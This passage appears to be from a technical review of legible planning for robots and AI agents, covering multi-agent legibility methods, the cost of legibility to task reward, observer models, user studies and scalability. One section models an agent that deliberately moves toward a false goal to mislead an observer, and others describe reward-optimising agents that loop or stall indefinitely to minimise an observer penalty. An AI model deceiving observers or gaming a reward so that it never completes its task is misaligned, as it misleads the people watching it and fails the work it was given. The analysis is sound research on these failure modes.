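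### Tests in a maze and among landmarks

The first test used a 10 × 16 maze with four exits. Only the leader knew which exit was the target, and both agents had to reach it. The table shows the average reward without the legibility bonus, after 250,000 episodes of training.

| Method | How the agents learn | Score | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with MAAL | Separate Q-tables, goal recognition and bonus | 0.89 | 1.3 |
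| Independent Q-learning | Each agent learns on its own | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| VDN | The team's value is the sum of the agents' values | 0.49 | 7.8 |
| MADDPG | Separate policies, with a critic that sees every agent's actions | 0.00 | 3.4 |
| QMIX | A neural network combines the agents' values | −0.09 | 10.3 |
| DQN with MAAL | Neural networks replace the Q-tables | −0.11 | 12.8 |
| SARSA with MAAL | Like Q-learning, but updates from the action actually taken next | −0.19 | 0.8 |
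| MAVEN | QMIX with better exploration | −0.22 | 17.8 |

Q-learning with MAAL beat every baseline by a wide margin, but the other two MAAL versions did worse than plain independent Q-learning. The scores also don't fit the stated rewards. With 1 point for finishing and a penalty of 0.1 per move, a team that scores 0.89 would have moved about one cell, so the penalty in the actual runs was probably smaller.

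The baselines lack both MAAL's goal recognition and its legibility bonus, so this table can't show how much legibility contributed. Comparing MAAL with and without the bonus can. For Q-learning without the bonus, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the episode to do it. With a large enough bonus weight, it identified the exit almost every time and needed about a quarter of the episode. Because this time is measured as a share of the episode's length, wandering after the follower has identified the exit would also reduce it.

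The bonus had a smaller effect on task performance. With SARSA, it raised the share of successful episodes from 15% to 20%, and the researchers report a 10% increase with DQN. Recognition kept improving as the weight w rose, but performance didn't. With w = 0.1 instead of 0.01, Q-learning's reward fell considerably and DQN's success rate dropped sharply. The researchers suggest the agents were making their behavior clear at the expense of finishing the task.

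The second test had three agents, six landmarks and continuous movement. The first agent knew the target, the second could see only the first, and the third could see only the second, so a misunderstanding could pass down the chain. MAAL scored best with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, at −1.39. It scored −1.55 with TD3 and −1.88 with DQN, which matched the best baseline, VDN. The reported scores don't include a run with goal recognition but no bonus.

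### Legible leaders in foraging and pursuit

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria and colleagues ask whether a team benefits if only some of its members are legible. They first train all the agents to do the task together as well as possible. Then some keep that policy while the others learn to maximise the PoLMDP score alongside them.

Faria and colleagues' method allows any mix of legible and reward-optimal agents, but in their experiments they compare only two teams, each with a leader and a follower. The leader knows the order of the targets, and is legible in one team and reward-optimal in the other. The follower is always reward-optimal and works out the next target by Bayesian inference. They didn't test a team of two legible agents, so their results don't show whether a second legible agent would help.

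In the foraging game, the two agents must work together to collect each of six food items. The researchers ran 250 simulations per team on each of seven grid sizes, with the same starting positions for both teams. On the 5 × 5 grid, the legible team took 38 steps on average and the optimal team took 39. On the 8 × 8 grid, the averages were 54 and 55. Neither difference was significant, but the legible team was significantly faster on the other five grids.

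The published test statistics show how consistent the advantage was. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen run with a legible leader needs fewer steps than one with an optimal leader, counting ties as half. If legibility made no difference, this chance would be 50%.

| Grid | Team finishes sooner | Follower identifies the next item sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Not significant | 57% |
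| 6 × 6 | 58% | 61% |
| 7 × 7 | 60% | 62% |
| 8 × 8 | Not significant | 72% |
| 10 × 10 | 59% | 76% |
| 15 × 15 | 59% | 79% |
| 20 × 20 | 57% | 75% |

(Faria and colleagues call the 5 × 5 result for identification significant but print p = 0.08. Their test statistic gives about 0.008, so the printed value has probably lost a zero.)

On the three largest grids, the follower identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner with a legible leader. The researchers report that the gap in steps to finish the task also tended to widen on larger grids. But the team with a legible leader had only a 57% to 60% chance of finishing sooner wherever the difference was significant, while its follower's chance of identifying the next item sooner rose well above 60%. The leader's longer routes may use up some of the time the follower saves, and some of the follower's early wrong guesses may delay it only slightly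 because it is walking in roughly the right direction anyway.

In the pursuit game, two hunters had to catch seven prey that always moved as far from the hunters as they could. On a 10 × 10 grid, the team with a legible leader took about 90 steps and the team without one took about 113. Both teams took about 135 steps on the 15 × 15 grid and about 315 on the 20 × 20 grid. On the largest grid, the legible leader didn't help the follower identify the next prey sooner either.

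Faria and colleagues suggest that prey have more room to cluster on large grids, so a leader gains enough by heading straight for its target to make up for being less clear. They also warn that transparency may help opponents, but their experiment doesn't test this, because the prey react only to the hunters' positions and don't try to guess which of them is the target. Faria and colleagues propose a leader that is legible while the prey are spread out and efficient once the prey start to cluster, much as Zhu and colleagues' robot returns to efficient building once its partner has understood.

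### Why the 2025 experiments used the PoLMDP

Faria and colleagues could have used the LI-POMDP but gave two reasons for keeping their own model. The first is that the LI-POMDP assumes every agent is legible. MAAL's published training procedure does give every agent the bonus, but the reward doesn't require this. Each agent has its own bonus, so a designer could set w to 0 for some of them, and in the maze only the leader has a goal to reveal.

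Their second reason is that the PoLMDP finds solutions faster than other methods and is just as legible. They cite their own earlier paper as evidence, but it first appeared in 2022, before the LI-POMDP existed. Neither *Teammates, Am I Clear?* nor the MAAL paper compares the PoLMDP and the LI-POMDP on the same task.

The two-stage training answers the objection that Q-values go out of date in a team, because the Q-values stop changing once the teammates' policies are frozen. This assumes that the leader's eventual partners behave like the ones it trained with, which is reasonable for two agents from the same training run. The assumption is less safe in the method's recommended use, where an agent joins a team it hasn't met before.

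The frozen teammates also limit what the leader can learn. The PoLMDP score depends on the state and the leader's action, so the leader earns the same reward whether or not the follower has understood. In MAAL, the leader's bonus stops once the follower is certain, leaving only the task reward. MAAL therefore better models a partner whose response matters, but it has to train a recogniser alongside the policies, and two of its three versions did poorly in the maze.

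## What does legibility cost, and does the agent still finish its task?

Choosing the more legible action doesn't make the agent less efficient when the options are equally good, as with Left and Up on the two-goal grid. Many tasks have no such tie. In the blocks example, the clearest way to start spelling ARMS is to pick up R, but this lengthens the whole plan from eight actions to ten.

Besides lengthening a route, legibility can bring a robot closer to obstacles than an observer expects. When Dragan and Srinivasa optimised a path past an obstacle for an observer who expects the robot to keep well clear of it, the optimiser moved the path much closer to the obstacle to make the goal clear. Sometimes no detour makes the goal clearer. If the robot is reaching for the middle one of several objects, leaning to either side suggests a different object, so the most legible path is the ordinary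 one.

A legible MDP doesn't limit how much task reward the agent gives up, because its own reward depends only on the observer's belief. A maximally legible policy can therefore be arbitrarily bad at its task. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, a car accelerates to show that it won't yield and may not stop when the car ahead slows down. A penalty for crashing affects this policy only through what the observer expects, so the designer can't make the car safe simply by raising it.

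### Limiting the loss

A constrained MDP, a widely used model for such conflicts, maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Here, the agent would be as legible as possible while keeping its expected task reward within a fixed amount of the best achievable. If that amount is 2 in the blocks example, the agent can open with R exactly once.

Miura and Zilberstein decided against this because the usual solution method, linear programming, needs variables for every reachable state, and a legible MDP can have very many states. They also point out that the limit applies only to expected returns, so it can allow rare disasters. Suppose a crash has a penalty of 1,000, and a car that never reacts to the traffic ahead crashes on one drive in a thousand. Its expected loss is 1 per drive, so a limit of 1 allows it.

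Their bound δ limits the loss from each action instead. In every state, whatever the observer believes, the policy must satisfy

V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)) ≤ δ.

Once the car ahead brakes, driving on loses close to 1,000, so any modest δ rules it out, however rarely the situation arises.

The third option is a weighted sum, in which the agent maximises task reward + w × legibility reward. The weight w sets how much task reward the agent will give up for each unit of legibility reward, as α does in learned policies. The opening with R lowers the total distance between belief and truth by about 1.2 and takes two extra actions, so the agent chooses it if w is above roughly 1.7.

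A weight that works well for one task can be useless in another. The table shows how Persiani and Hellström's weight on plan length affected the chosen plans in two of their domains. Lengths are relative to the optimal plan.

| Length weight | Blocks world | Campus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 6.24 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.54 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A weight of 0.01 shortens the blocks plans by more than half and leaves the campus plans unchanged. The weight also matters more when the planner considers more candidate plans. With no weight, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 200 raised the average legibility gain from 1.31 to 1.54, but it also raised the average length from 1.36 to 2.09 times the optimum. With a weight of 0.01, the length rose only from 1.18 to 1.36 times the optimum, and the gain hardly changed.

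The reported gains for positive weights are probably too low. In blocks world, the gain falls from 2.44 to 1.87 when the weight goes from 0 to 0.001, yet the plans stay the same length. The planner would accept less legibility only for a shorter plan, so the reported gains seem to include the length penalty.

### How much can δ cost in total?

The rule limits the loss per action, and the total loss follows from it. Let L(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s) be the total task reward that a policy π loses from state s onwards, and let a be the action it takes there. The reward for that action is the same whether the agent behaves optimally afterwards or follows π, so it cancels out:

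L(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) L(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The part in brackets is at most δ. The same holds for the next action, whose loss counts γ times as much, and so on. With discounting, the total loss is therefore at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ).

Without discounting, it is at most Hδ if the task ends within H steps.

These are worst cases, and the real loss can be much smaller. On the grid without discounting, a δ of 1.9 guarantees a loss of at most 9.5 over a five-step task, but the agent loses nothing, because a single wasted step would lose 2, more than δ allows. With δ = 2, it can waste any number of steps. No value of δ allows one wasted step but not more, whereas a limit of 2 on the total loss would. In the blocks example, a δ of 2 lets the agent pick up R at the start, but also lets it keep picking R up and putting it down.

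The agent can follow the rule and still never reach its goal. Suppose γ = 0.9 on the grid. A wasted step now loses 1.9 × 0.9^d, where d is the distance to A. This loss is 1.12 at five steps from A and 1.25 at four. With δ = 1.2, the rule allows an agent at (0,0) to step away from A and back forever. The agent then loses 5.9 in total, well within the guaranteed limit of 12.

### Why an agent may never finish

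Once the observer is convinced, the penalty for her remaining doubt is close to zero, so a purely legible agent has little reason to finish its task. After two steps Left on the grid, the agent is in A's column and the observer's belief in A is 0.98. If the agent then walks up to A, its total penalty for the whole route is 0.226. If it instead steps up and down in the column forever, the total is 0.236, only 0.01 more. The total stays this low because the softmax observer treats each of those steps as further evidence for A, so the penalty shrinks by more than a third each time.

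Even this small difference exists only if reaching A stops the penalties. Miura and Zilberstein's "declare" action ensures this by ending the task and leaving the observer certain. Every step before that action has some penalty.

A small penalty per step isn't always enough to stop the agent from delaying its task. In the maze of Lepers and colleagues, the agent kept returning to a visible cell to reduce the observer's doubt before it set off along a hidden path. Suppose ten hidden steps remain, each with a penalty of 0.10 for the observer's doubt. A return trip to the visible cell adds two steps, with penalties of 0.10 and 0.05, but halves the penalty for every later step, so the total penalty falls from 1.00 to 0.65. Further trips halve the penalty per step again.

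| Return trips | Total penalty for doubt | Total with 0.01 added per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Endless | 0.30 | Infinite |

Without a penalty for moving, another trip always helps a little, so the best policy is never to leave. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, the best number of trips is five, and the agent finishes in 20 moves instead of 10.

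If only three hidden steps remained, a return trip would gain nothing even without a move cost. Lepers and colleagues saw the same thing in a smaller maze, where the goal was close to the visible cells. The remaining doubt affected only one more step, and the agent went straight to its goal.

### Making sure that it finishes

Lepers and colleagues give a condition under which the agent is certain to finish. They ask when the problem is a valid stochastic shortest-path problem, which is an MDP without discounting that meets two requirements:

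- From every state, some policy is certain to reach the end.
- Any policy that might never reach the end has a value of minus infinity.

They prove that both hold if the reward for every step before the task ends is at most some fixed negative number. The first holds because the agent can always ignore the observer and do the task as usual. The second holds because a policy that might never finish risks an unlimited total penalty.

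Making every reward negative doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its task. In the example above, the penalties for endless return trips shrink towards zero and add up to only 0.30. The usual rewards for legibility, explicability and predictability can all come arbitrarily close to zero, so they don't meet the condition. Lepers and colleagues describe a simple fix of adding λ times an ordinary task cost, with λ greater than zero. Even a tiny λ makes the total penalty for endless wandering infinite, but a larger one is needed to make the agent finish quickly. In the example, raising the cost per move from 0.01 to 0.10 reduces the best number of return trips from five to one.

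An agent may still finish its task when its reward doesn't meet the condition. In the mazes, the explicability reward alone was enough, because an agent has to get on with its task to seem purposeful. With the action-predictability reward alone, the agent didn't finish. It went to a place where it could repeat "down" forever without moving. The observer was wrong about the agent's location but kept predicting "down" correctly, so the agent received no penalty and had no reason to leave. Adding the move cost fixed this.

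The experiments used discounting, which the proof doesn't cover. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per move adds up to at most 1, even if the agent wanders forever. That was enough to prevent endless wandering in these mazes, but it might not be in a much larger one.

### When exaggeration confuses people

Past a certain point, giving up more efficiency makes an agent harder to understand. This is why Dragan and Srinivasa limit the cost C of the whole movement. They call the region within the limit a trust region. (They call the limit β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.)

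The cost limit has no effect until the path's cost reaches it. The optimiser then improves legibility − λC, setting λ so that the cost C stays at the limit. The constraint therefore works like a weighted sum whose weight depends on the scene.

To find a good limit, the researchers showed people a 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Each person saw either the direct path or a path with a limit of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. Across 297 usable answers, every limit of 20 or more scored significantly better than the direct path, and 40 scored best.

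Dragan and Srinivasa had expected the score to fall at high limits, but it only levelled off. They noticed that with a limit of 320, people guessed either at the beginning or at the end, so the score contained little information about the middle of the movement. In a second study, 90 people watched only the first half, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was higher with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. The paper calls the difference significant but prints p = 0.45, probably a misprint for 0.045. People who saw the path with a limit of 320 were also much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

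The evidence that exaggeration can backfire therefore comes mainly from the smaller study, which used one simple scene. The best limit, 40, depends on the size of that scene and on how the researchers defined cost, so a designer would have to find a new limit for another task.

Adding the random agent to the observer's candidates is one way to model the belief that the agent is heading for neither goal. Without the random agent, a third step Left on the grid, which takes the agent past A's column, raises the belief in A from 0.982 to 0.989, as much as a step Up does. With it, a step Up raises the belief from 0.75 to 0.89, while a third Left lowers it to 0.54. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) combined legibility with explicability in this way in a maze, and the agent took a smaller detour. Adding the random agent could replace part of the trust region, but only if a person who thinks a robot is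 malfunctioning expects it to behave more or less randomly.

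## Do observers recognise the goal sooner, and what if they reason differently than assumed?

People recognise the goal of a legible policy more often than the goal of an optimal one, and probably sooner. Faria and colleagues tested their PoLMDP policies online with 150 participants, who watched short videos of a robot and guessed which of several listed goals it was heading for.

| | Legible policy | Optimal policy |
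|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 85% | 70% |
| Average time to guess | 15.67 seconds | 18.22 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

People guessed wrong 30% of the time when they watched the optimal policy and 15% when they watched the legible one. Their confidence differed much less, averaging 5.78 even for the optimal policy, so asking people whether they understood a robot is a poor way to measure whether they did.

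The difference in time is harder to interpret because Faria and colleagues counted a wrong guess as taking the whole length of the video. The optimal policy led to more wrong guesses, which raised its average time even if nobody took longer to answer. If the videos lasted 30 seconds, correct guesses could have taken 13.1 seconds with either policy and still produced the averages of 15.67 and 18.22. If they lasted 20 seconds, correct guesses would have come about 2.5 seconds sooner with the legible policy. The accuracy result is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

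In *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein also report what they call initial evidence that people could better interpret legible behaviour in environments with uncertain outcomes.

### What a video test can show

Asking people to watch a video and choose the goal from a list matches the softmax observer, which also chooses from a list. But this test misses some failures of legible policies. When Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a very exaggerated path, many believed the dot was heading for neither goal. A participant who has to choose from a list can't express that, and may choose the right goal while thinking the robot is broken.

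Participants who choose from a list of goals will also sometimes pick the right one by luck. With two goals, someone who has no idea is right half the time. If 70% of the answers in such a test are correct, perhaps only 40% of the participants recognised the goal and half of the others guessed it. If 85% are correct, the same reasoning suggests that 70% recognised it. Lucky guesses are less common with a longer list, so a designer can't compare the percentages from two studies without knowing how many goals each one listed.

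Participants in a video study also know that there is a goal to guess and have nothing else to do, whereas a person working next to a robot may look up only when it comes close. Busch and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues ran experiments in which people had to act on what they understood. This is closer to real use, but the studies had 30 and 10 participants, respectively.

Legibility also depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that methods for generating legible motion had assumed an observer who can see everything, whereas a real person has a viewpoint that biases what she perceives. Suppose someone watches the two-goal grid at floor level from far to the right. She can see the agent move up and down, but a step Left only takes it slightly further away, and A is directly behind B. For her, the sideways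 route is no clearer than the upwards route. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore project the path and the goals onto a plane that faces the observer, and score legibility on that plane.

Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni address a similar problem in navigation, where a robot may make an informative movement outside the observer's field of view. Their planner places such movements where a particular observer can easily see them. They tested it online with 300 people, who watched videos of robot waiters in a restaurant from a customer's point of view. *Through the Clutter*, a paper on legible motion, notes that other tests were less realistic. Bied and Chetouani evaluated their method in an abstract graphical environment without a user study, and an earlier method by Faria's group for several observers used simulated videos of an uncluttered scene.

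### An algorithm as the observer

Faria and colleagues also tested whether a machine learner using inverse reinforcement learning can recover the agent's goal more easily from legible examples than from optimal ones. When each example was an isolated state-action pair, the learner was right about 80% of the time after five legible examples or seven optimal ones. When the examples were whole trajectories, there was no significant difference.

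The two-goal grid suggests an explanation. Suppose β is 1 and the examples come from random cells below the goals and between their columns. A legible agent heading for A steps Left in each of these cells, so after two examples the learner's belief in A is 0.98. An optimal agent that chooses randomly between equally good actions steps Left half the time and Up half the time. After two of its examples, the learner's belief in A is 0.50, 0.88 or 0.98, depending on whether none, one or both were Left, and the average is 0.81.

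By the end of a complete trajectory, the optimal agent has given nearly the same evidence whichever route it takes, because every five-step route from (0,0) to A contains two steps Left. The sideways route ends with a belief of 0.996 and the upwards route with 0.98. Legibility mainly changes when the evidence arrives, which matters to a person who has to react while the robot is still moving but not to a learner that receives the whole trajectory at once.

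The PoLMDP scores each state and action as if nothing had come before. That assumption is correct for a learner given unconnected examples, but questionable for a person who watches continuously. The learner's formula also has the same form as the softmax rule, so the test can't show what happens when the learner reasons differently from what the planner assumes.

### A wrong value of β

The rationality parameter β has no natural value, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Miura and Zilberstein used β = 1 in one maze, 0.25 at the crosswalk and 0.3 in a later maze. If the planner's β is too high, the agent overestimates how much the observer learns from its actions.

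Suppose an agent on the two-goal grid plans for an observer with β = 1, but the real observer has β = 0.3. After two steps Left, the agent calculates that the observer's belief in A is 0.98, but it is only 0.77. When the agent reaches A, the calculated belief is 0.996 and the real one is 0.84. An agent that stops signalling when the calculated belief reaches 0.9 would stop after two steps, although the real belief never gets that high. If the planner's β is too low, the agent keeps taking detours after the observer has already understood.

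With two goals, a wrong β doesn't change which action is clearest. With three, it can. Suppose one action is as good for goal C as for the true goal, but 4 points worse for goal B. Another action is 1 point worse for both B and C. If the normalising sums in the softmax rule are the same for every goal and the observer starts with equal beliefs, the results are:

| | Belief in the true goal, β = 1 | Belief in the true goal, β = 0.5 |
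|---|---|---|
| Action that rules out B only | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Action that counts slightly against B and C | 0.58 | 0.45 |

A designer can estimate β from people's answers. After one step Left on the grid, the model predicts a belief in A of 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)). If people in a test are on average 65% sure of A at that point, β is about 0.31. This estimate is for one group and one step, and β may differ between people.

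### A goal missing from the list

The planner and the observer may also consider different goals. Suppose the observer thinks the agent might be heading for a charging point at (−4,0), which isn't on the planner's list. The agent is going to A and takes the sideways route to rule out B. After two steps Left, the planner's estimate of the observer's belief in A is 0.98, but her actual belief is 0.28 because she gives the charging point a probability of 0.72.

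A third step, Up, raises her belief in A to 0.73. But if the planner's list had included the charging point, the agent could have stepped Up and then Left, bringing her belief to 0.74 in two steps. Starting upwards, which looks worst when there are only two goals, would have been better than starting sideways.

If the true goal is missing from the observer's list, no action can help her recognise it. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so clear behaviour only makes her more confident in whichever listed goal fits it best. An agent that assumes her list includes the true goal would wrongly calculate that she is learning it.

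### A different idea of what is efficient

*Explicable Policy Search*, a paper on agents that try to meet people's expectations, notes that those expectations may not match the agent's optimal behaviour, for instance because a person understands the task only partly or incorrectly.

Suppose (0,0) has walls on every side except the left, and the observer's map doesn't show them. The agent is heading for B. It has to step Left first, and it assumes the observer knows this and will learn nothing from the step. The table shows the agent's estimates of the observer's beliefs and her real beliefs, with β = 1 for both.

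| Step | Agent's estimate of the belief in B | Observer's belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Up | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.99 | 0.88 |

After three steps, the agent calculates that the observer is almost sure of B, but she is undecided. The model can correct for this if the designer knows the observer's map. Persiani and Hellström's scout robot uses the commander's map for this purpose. The designer still has to find out what the observer believes about the task.

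### When the observer knows that the agent is signalling

The softmax observer assumes that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching, which Miura and Zilberstein call the "keyhole setting". A legible agent breaks this assumption by design.

If the observer realises this, she learns more from each signal. Suppose she expects the agent to choose its actions as Persiani and Hellström's adjusted agent does, with a legibility weight of 1 and β = 1. She then expects an agent heading for A to step Left with probability 0.60, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary agent, and an agent heading for B to do so with probability 0.01, compared with 0.06. After one step Left, her belief in A is 0.98. An observer who suspects nothing needs two steps to reach that level.

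But an observer who knows that the agent is trying to influence her may wonder whether it is honest. Miura and Zilberstein give the example of an agent with two possible goals, X and Y, that goes towards Y to mislead an observer. If she knows this, she may infer that its goal is X. On the two-goal grid, a deceptive agent heading for B would act like an honest agent heading for A. The table shows how one step Left changes different observers' beliefs, which all start at 50–50.

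| Observer | Belief in A after one step Left |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the signalling | 0.88 |
| Expects honest signalling | 0.98 |
| Thinks there is a 20% chance of deception | 0.79 |
| Thinks there is a 50% chance of deception | 0.50 |

A little suspicion makes an informed observer less certain than an uninformed one. If she puts the chance of deception at 50%, she learns nothing from the step, and above 50% it counts as evidence for B.

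A designer can build such an observer into an OAMDP, but has to decide how many levels of reasoning people use and how much they trust the agent. Both can change during an interaction. Someone who has watched a robot exaggerate its movements a few times may start to expect the exaggeration, and someone it has misled once may stop trusting it. Telling people in advance that a robot will try to make its goal clear could also change how they interpret its first move.

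The results of Faria and colleagues can't show which kind of observer people resemble, because the unaware observer and the one who expects honest signalling both learn more from a legible route than from an ambiguous one. Either observer would identify the goal correctly more often, as the participants did. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how strongly people hold their beliefs after single steps, and vary what people know about the robot.

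### Learning the observer model from people's guesses

*SLOT-V* presents a way to learn an observer model from data, which designers could use instead of choosing a model themselves. A neural network assigns a value to how strongly a given position of the robot's hand suggests a given goal. The method adds up these values along the movement to get a score for each goal, and a softmax converts the scores into the probabilities that an observer would choose each goal. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match a set of labels.

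The labels can be the shares of people who guessed each goal after watching a movement, which many studies of legible motion already collect. In the experiments, however, the labels came from four existing formulas for legibility. The results therefore show that the network can imitate these formulas. *SLOT-V* names training on human labels as the next step.

The training data contained 100,000 random movements of a simulated robot arm in 250 scenes with different arrangements of cubes. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of T-REX, an IRL method that learns from pairs of movements ranked by legibility. The test scenes were new and had a number of goals that did not occur in training.

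| Formula to imitate | SLOT-V | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Zhao and colleagues, distance | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Zhao and colleagues, fast approach | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The network can handle new numbers of goals because it judges each goal separately and sees only the hand's position relative to that goal. A limitation of this design is that two movements that pass through the same points in a different order get the same total score.

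The main obstacle to using people is the amount of data needed. *SLOT-V* needed about 10,000 different examples to reach 80% accuracy, and T-REX needed ten times as many. If each participant labelled 20 movements and each movement needed ten guesses to estimate the shares, 10,000 movements would take 5,000 participants. *SLOT-V* describes 10,000 examples as too many to label by hand, but suggests that choosing them more cleverly might reduce the number.

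It also suggests learning only some parameters of an explicit formula, mainly for applications where safety matters, because designers can analyse a formula more easily than a network. For the softmax observer, β could be the only learned parameter, and designers could estimate it with a small study. But they couldn't use that estimate to detect a goal they had left off the list, or a wall that people don't know about.

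### How people interpret an agent that is still learning

Observer models usually infer only the agent's goal. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what else people infer when they watch an agent during training. They first interviewed nine people who watched videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a small grid with holes. The participants talked about the agent's goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning.

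Some of the goals people mentioned weren't in the agent's reward. For example, they thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward had no term for safety. An observer model with a fixed list of destinations can't represent this mistake, because people were right about the destination but wrong about how the agent wanted to get there. This matters for legibility because someone who expects caution will be surprised by a direct path past a hole.

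In a second study, 34 people watched two simulated robots at three stages of learning. One was a cleaning robot trained by Q-learning, and the other was a robot arm that learned to push a box of medicine across a table, using a neural network method for continuous movement. People's estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time and followed its real progress. Early on, they often said the robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but such comments had almost disappeared by the last video.

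The softmax observer can't make this distinction. If an untrained agent heading for A steps Right at random, the observer's belief in B rises to 0.88. A person who thinks the agent is still exploring would probably be less sure. One way to model this person is to let β increase as the agent improves, since with β = 0.3, one step Right raises the belief in B only to 0.65. Another way is to add "still exploring" to the candidate types, much as Miura and Zilberstein add a random agent.

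The second study doesn't measure how well people recognise goals, because Hilpert and colleagues told the participants what each robot had to do and how its rewards worked. The questions also mentioned goals, knowledge, decisions and learning by name, so it isn't surprising that people talked about all four. The interviews are less affected by this, but they included a question about the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it as if it were a person. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge this and dropped the wording in the second study. The work is still useful for legibility because people changed their explanations as the behaviour changed, whereas most planners model the observer as interpreting behaviour in one fixed way.

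### Combining actions with messages

An agent that can't make itself clear through its actions could say what it is doing. Miura and Zilberstein's communicative OAMDP is a model for planning actions and messages together. In its simplest version, the observer treats actions and messages as independent evidence.

How useful a message is depends on what the actions already show. Suppose an agent on the two-goal grid can say "A" or "B". With the probabilities from Miura and Zilberstein's experiments, 0.4 for a true message and 0.1 for a false one, saying "A" multiplies the odds of A by 4. If the agent says it with its first step, the total distance between belief and truth falls by 0.17 on the sideways route and by 1.41 on the upwards route. With a penalty of 0.5 per message, the agent should speak only if it has to go upwards.

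The timing of the message also matters. On the upwards route, a message at the fourth step would lower the total by only 0.14, because by then the agent is turning towards A anyway.

Miura and Zilberstein's maze example has five goals, each with a colour and a shape. The agent is heading for C and moves diagonally, which counts against B and D but fits A, C and E equally well. It then says "green", which counts against E, and "square", which counts against A. According to Miura and Zilberstein, the agent waits to say "green" because D is also green, so an early message would leave the observer with a high belief in A, C and D.

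This reason isn't entirely convincing. In their model, the observer ends up with the same belief whichever order the evidence arrives in, and a true message in this maze never lowers her belief in the true goal. An early message would therefore leave her better informed in the meantime. Waiting can make sense if sending a message carries a penalty and later events might make the message unnecessary, or if discounting makes a later penalty smaller.

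Messages are more clearly useful when an action fails. In another example, a robot arm sorts rubbish, and an observer isn't sure whether it knows that bottles belong in the recycling bin and not in the trash. Suppose the arm drops an item in the intended bin 80% of the time and accidentally in each of the other two 10% of the time, and the observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot knows where bottles go. If a bottle lands in the trash, that probability falls to 0.11. If the robot announced "recycling" beforehand, she also has evidence of which bin it intended, and the probability is 0.33. It would be 1 if she trusted the robot's announcements completely.

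Miura and Zilberstein's experiments measure how well their algorithm solves such problems, and the observer's trust in messages is an assumption like β.

Messages can also make up for some errors in the observer model, if the agent knows that it needs them. On the grid with hidden walls, when the agent is heading for B, the observer's belief in B is 0.12 after the first step. Saying "B" at that point would raise it to 0.35, and saying it twice would raise it to 0.68. But the agent assumes that the observer knows about the walls, so it calculates that her belief is still 0.50 and that its later steps will soon make the goal clear. If the penalty for messages were high enough, it would say nothing.

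## How far do the methods scale to many goals, large environments and learned agents?

A planner that ignores the observer's history can handle thousands of states and at least ten goals, but one that tracks the observer's belief already has trouble with a few hundred states. Faria and colleagues found this when they compared their PoLMDP with the legible MDP in simulated mazes, where a robot could move in four directions or wait.

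### The timing test

In one set of mazes, each maze had 625 states and 3 to 10 goals. In the other, each had 40 to 5,625 states and six goals, except the smallest, which had room for only three. For each maze, the researchers drew 250 pairs of a starting cell and a goal, and gave each method up to two hours per pair.

The PoLMDP planner found a solution every time. The legible MDP failed on 4% to 13% of pairs in mazes with at most 100 states, and on about 40% to 60% of pairs in larger mazes.

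The published average times understate this gap. Faria and colleagues wanted the same number of results from every maze, so they removed slow runs to keep 100 pairs per maze. The averages leave out every pair that the legible MDP failed to solve. If it failed on 60% of pairs and took an average of 20 minutes on the others, the published average would be 20 minutes, but the real average would be at least 80 minutes because each failed run took two hours.

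Each method scored better on its own measure of legibility. When the number of goals varied, these differences weren't significant, and Faria and colleagues conclude that the PoLMDP is about as legible as the legible MDP. This conclusion is less secure than the one about speed, because it covers only pairs that the legible MDP could solve, which were probably the easier ones, and because the researchers didn't show people the legible MDP's behaviour.

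Slow planning may not explain all the failures. Routes in the largest maze are about three times as long as those in the 625-state maze, yet the failure rate stayed in the same range. Some agents may have wandered without reaching the goal, because a purely legible agent has little reason to finish its task. The failure rates don't distinguish wandering from slow planning.

The comparison is also a few years old. The current version of the paper dates from December 2023, before Miura and colleagues published their grid-based planners for observer-aware MDPs in July 2024. Their faster planner performed about as well as the existing approach, so it might not have closed the gap. The 2025 team experiments by Faria and colleagues don't include a new timing test.

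### What states, distance and goals each add

The PoLMDP planner's computation depends mainly on the number of states. With 5,625 states, five actions and six goals, it computes about 197,000 Q-values, which is a small computation. Each solution covers every starting cell, so solving 12 MDPs, one ordinary and one legible per goal, is enough for all 250 pairs in a six-goal maze.

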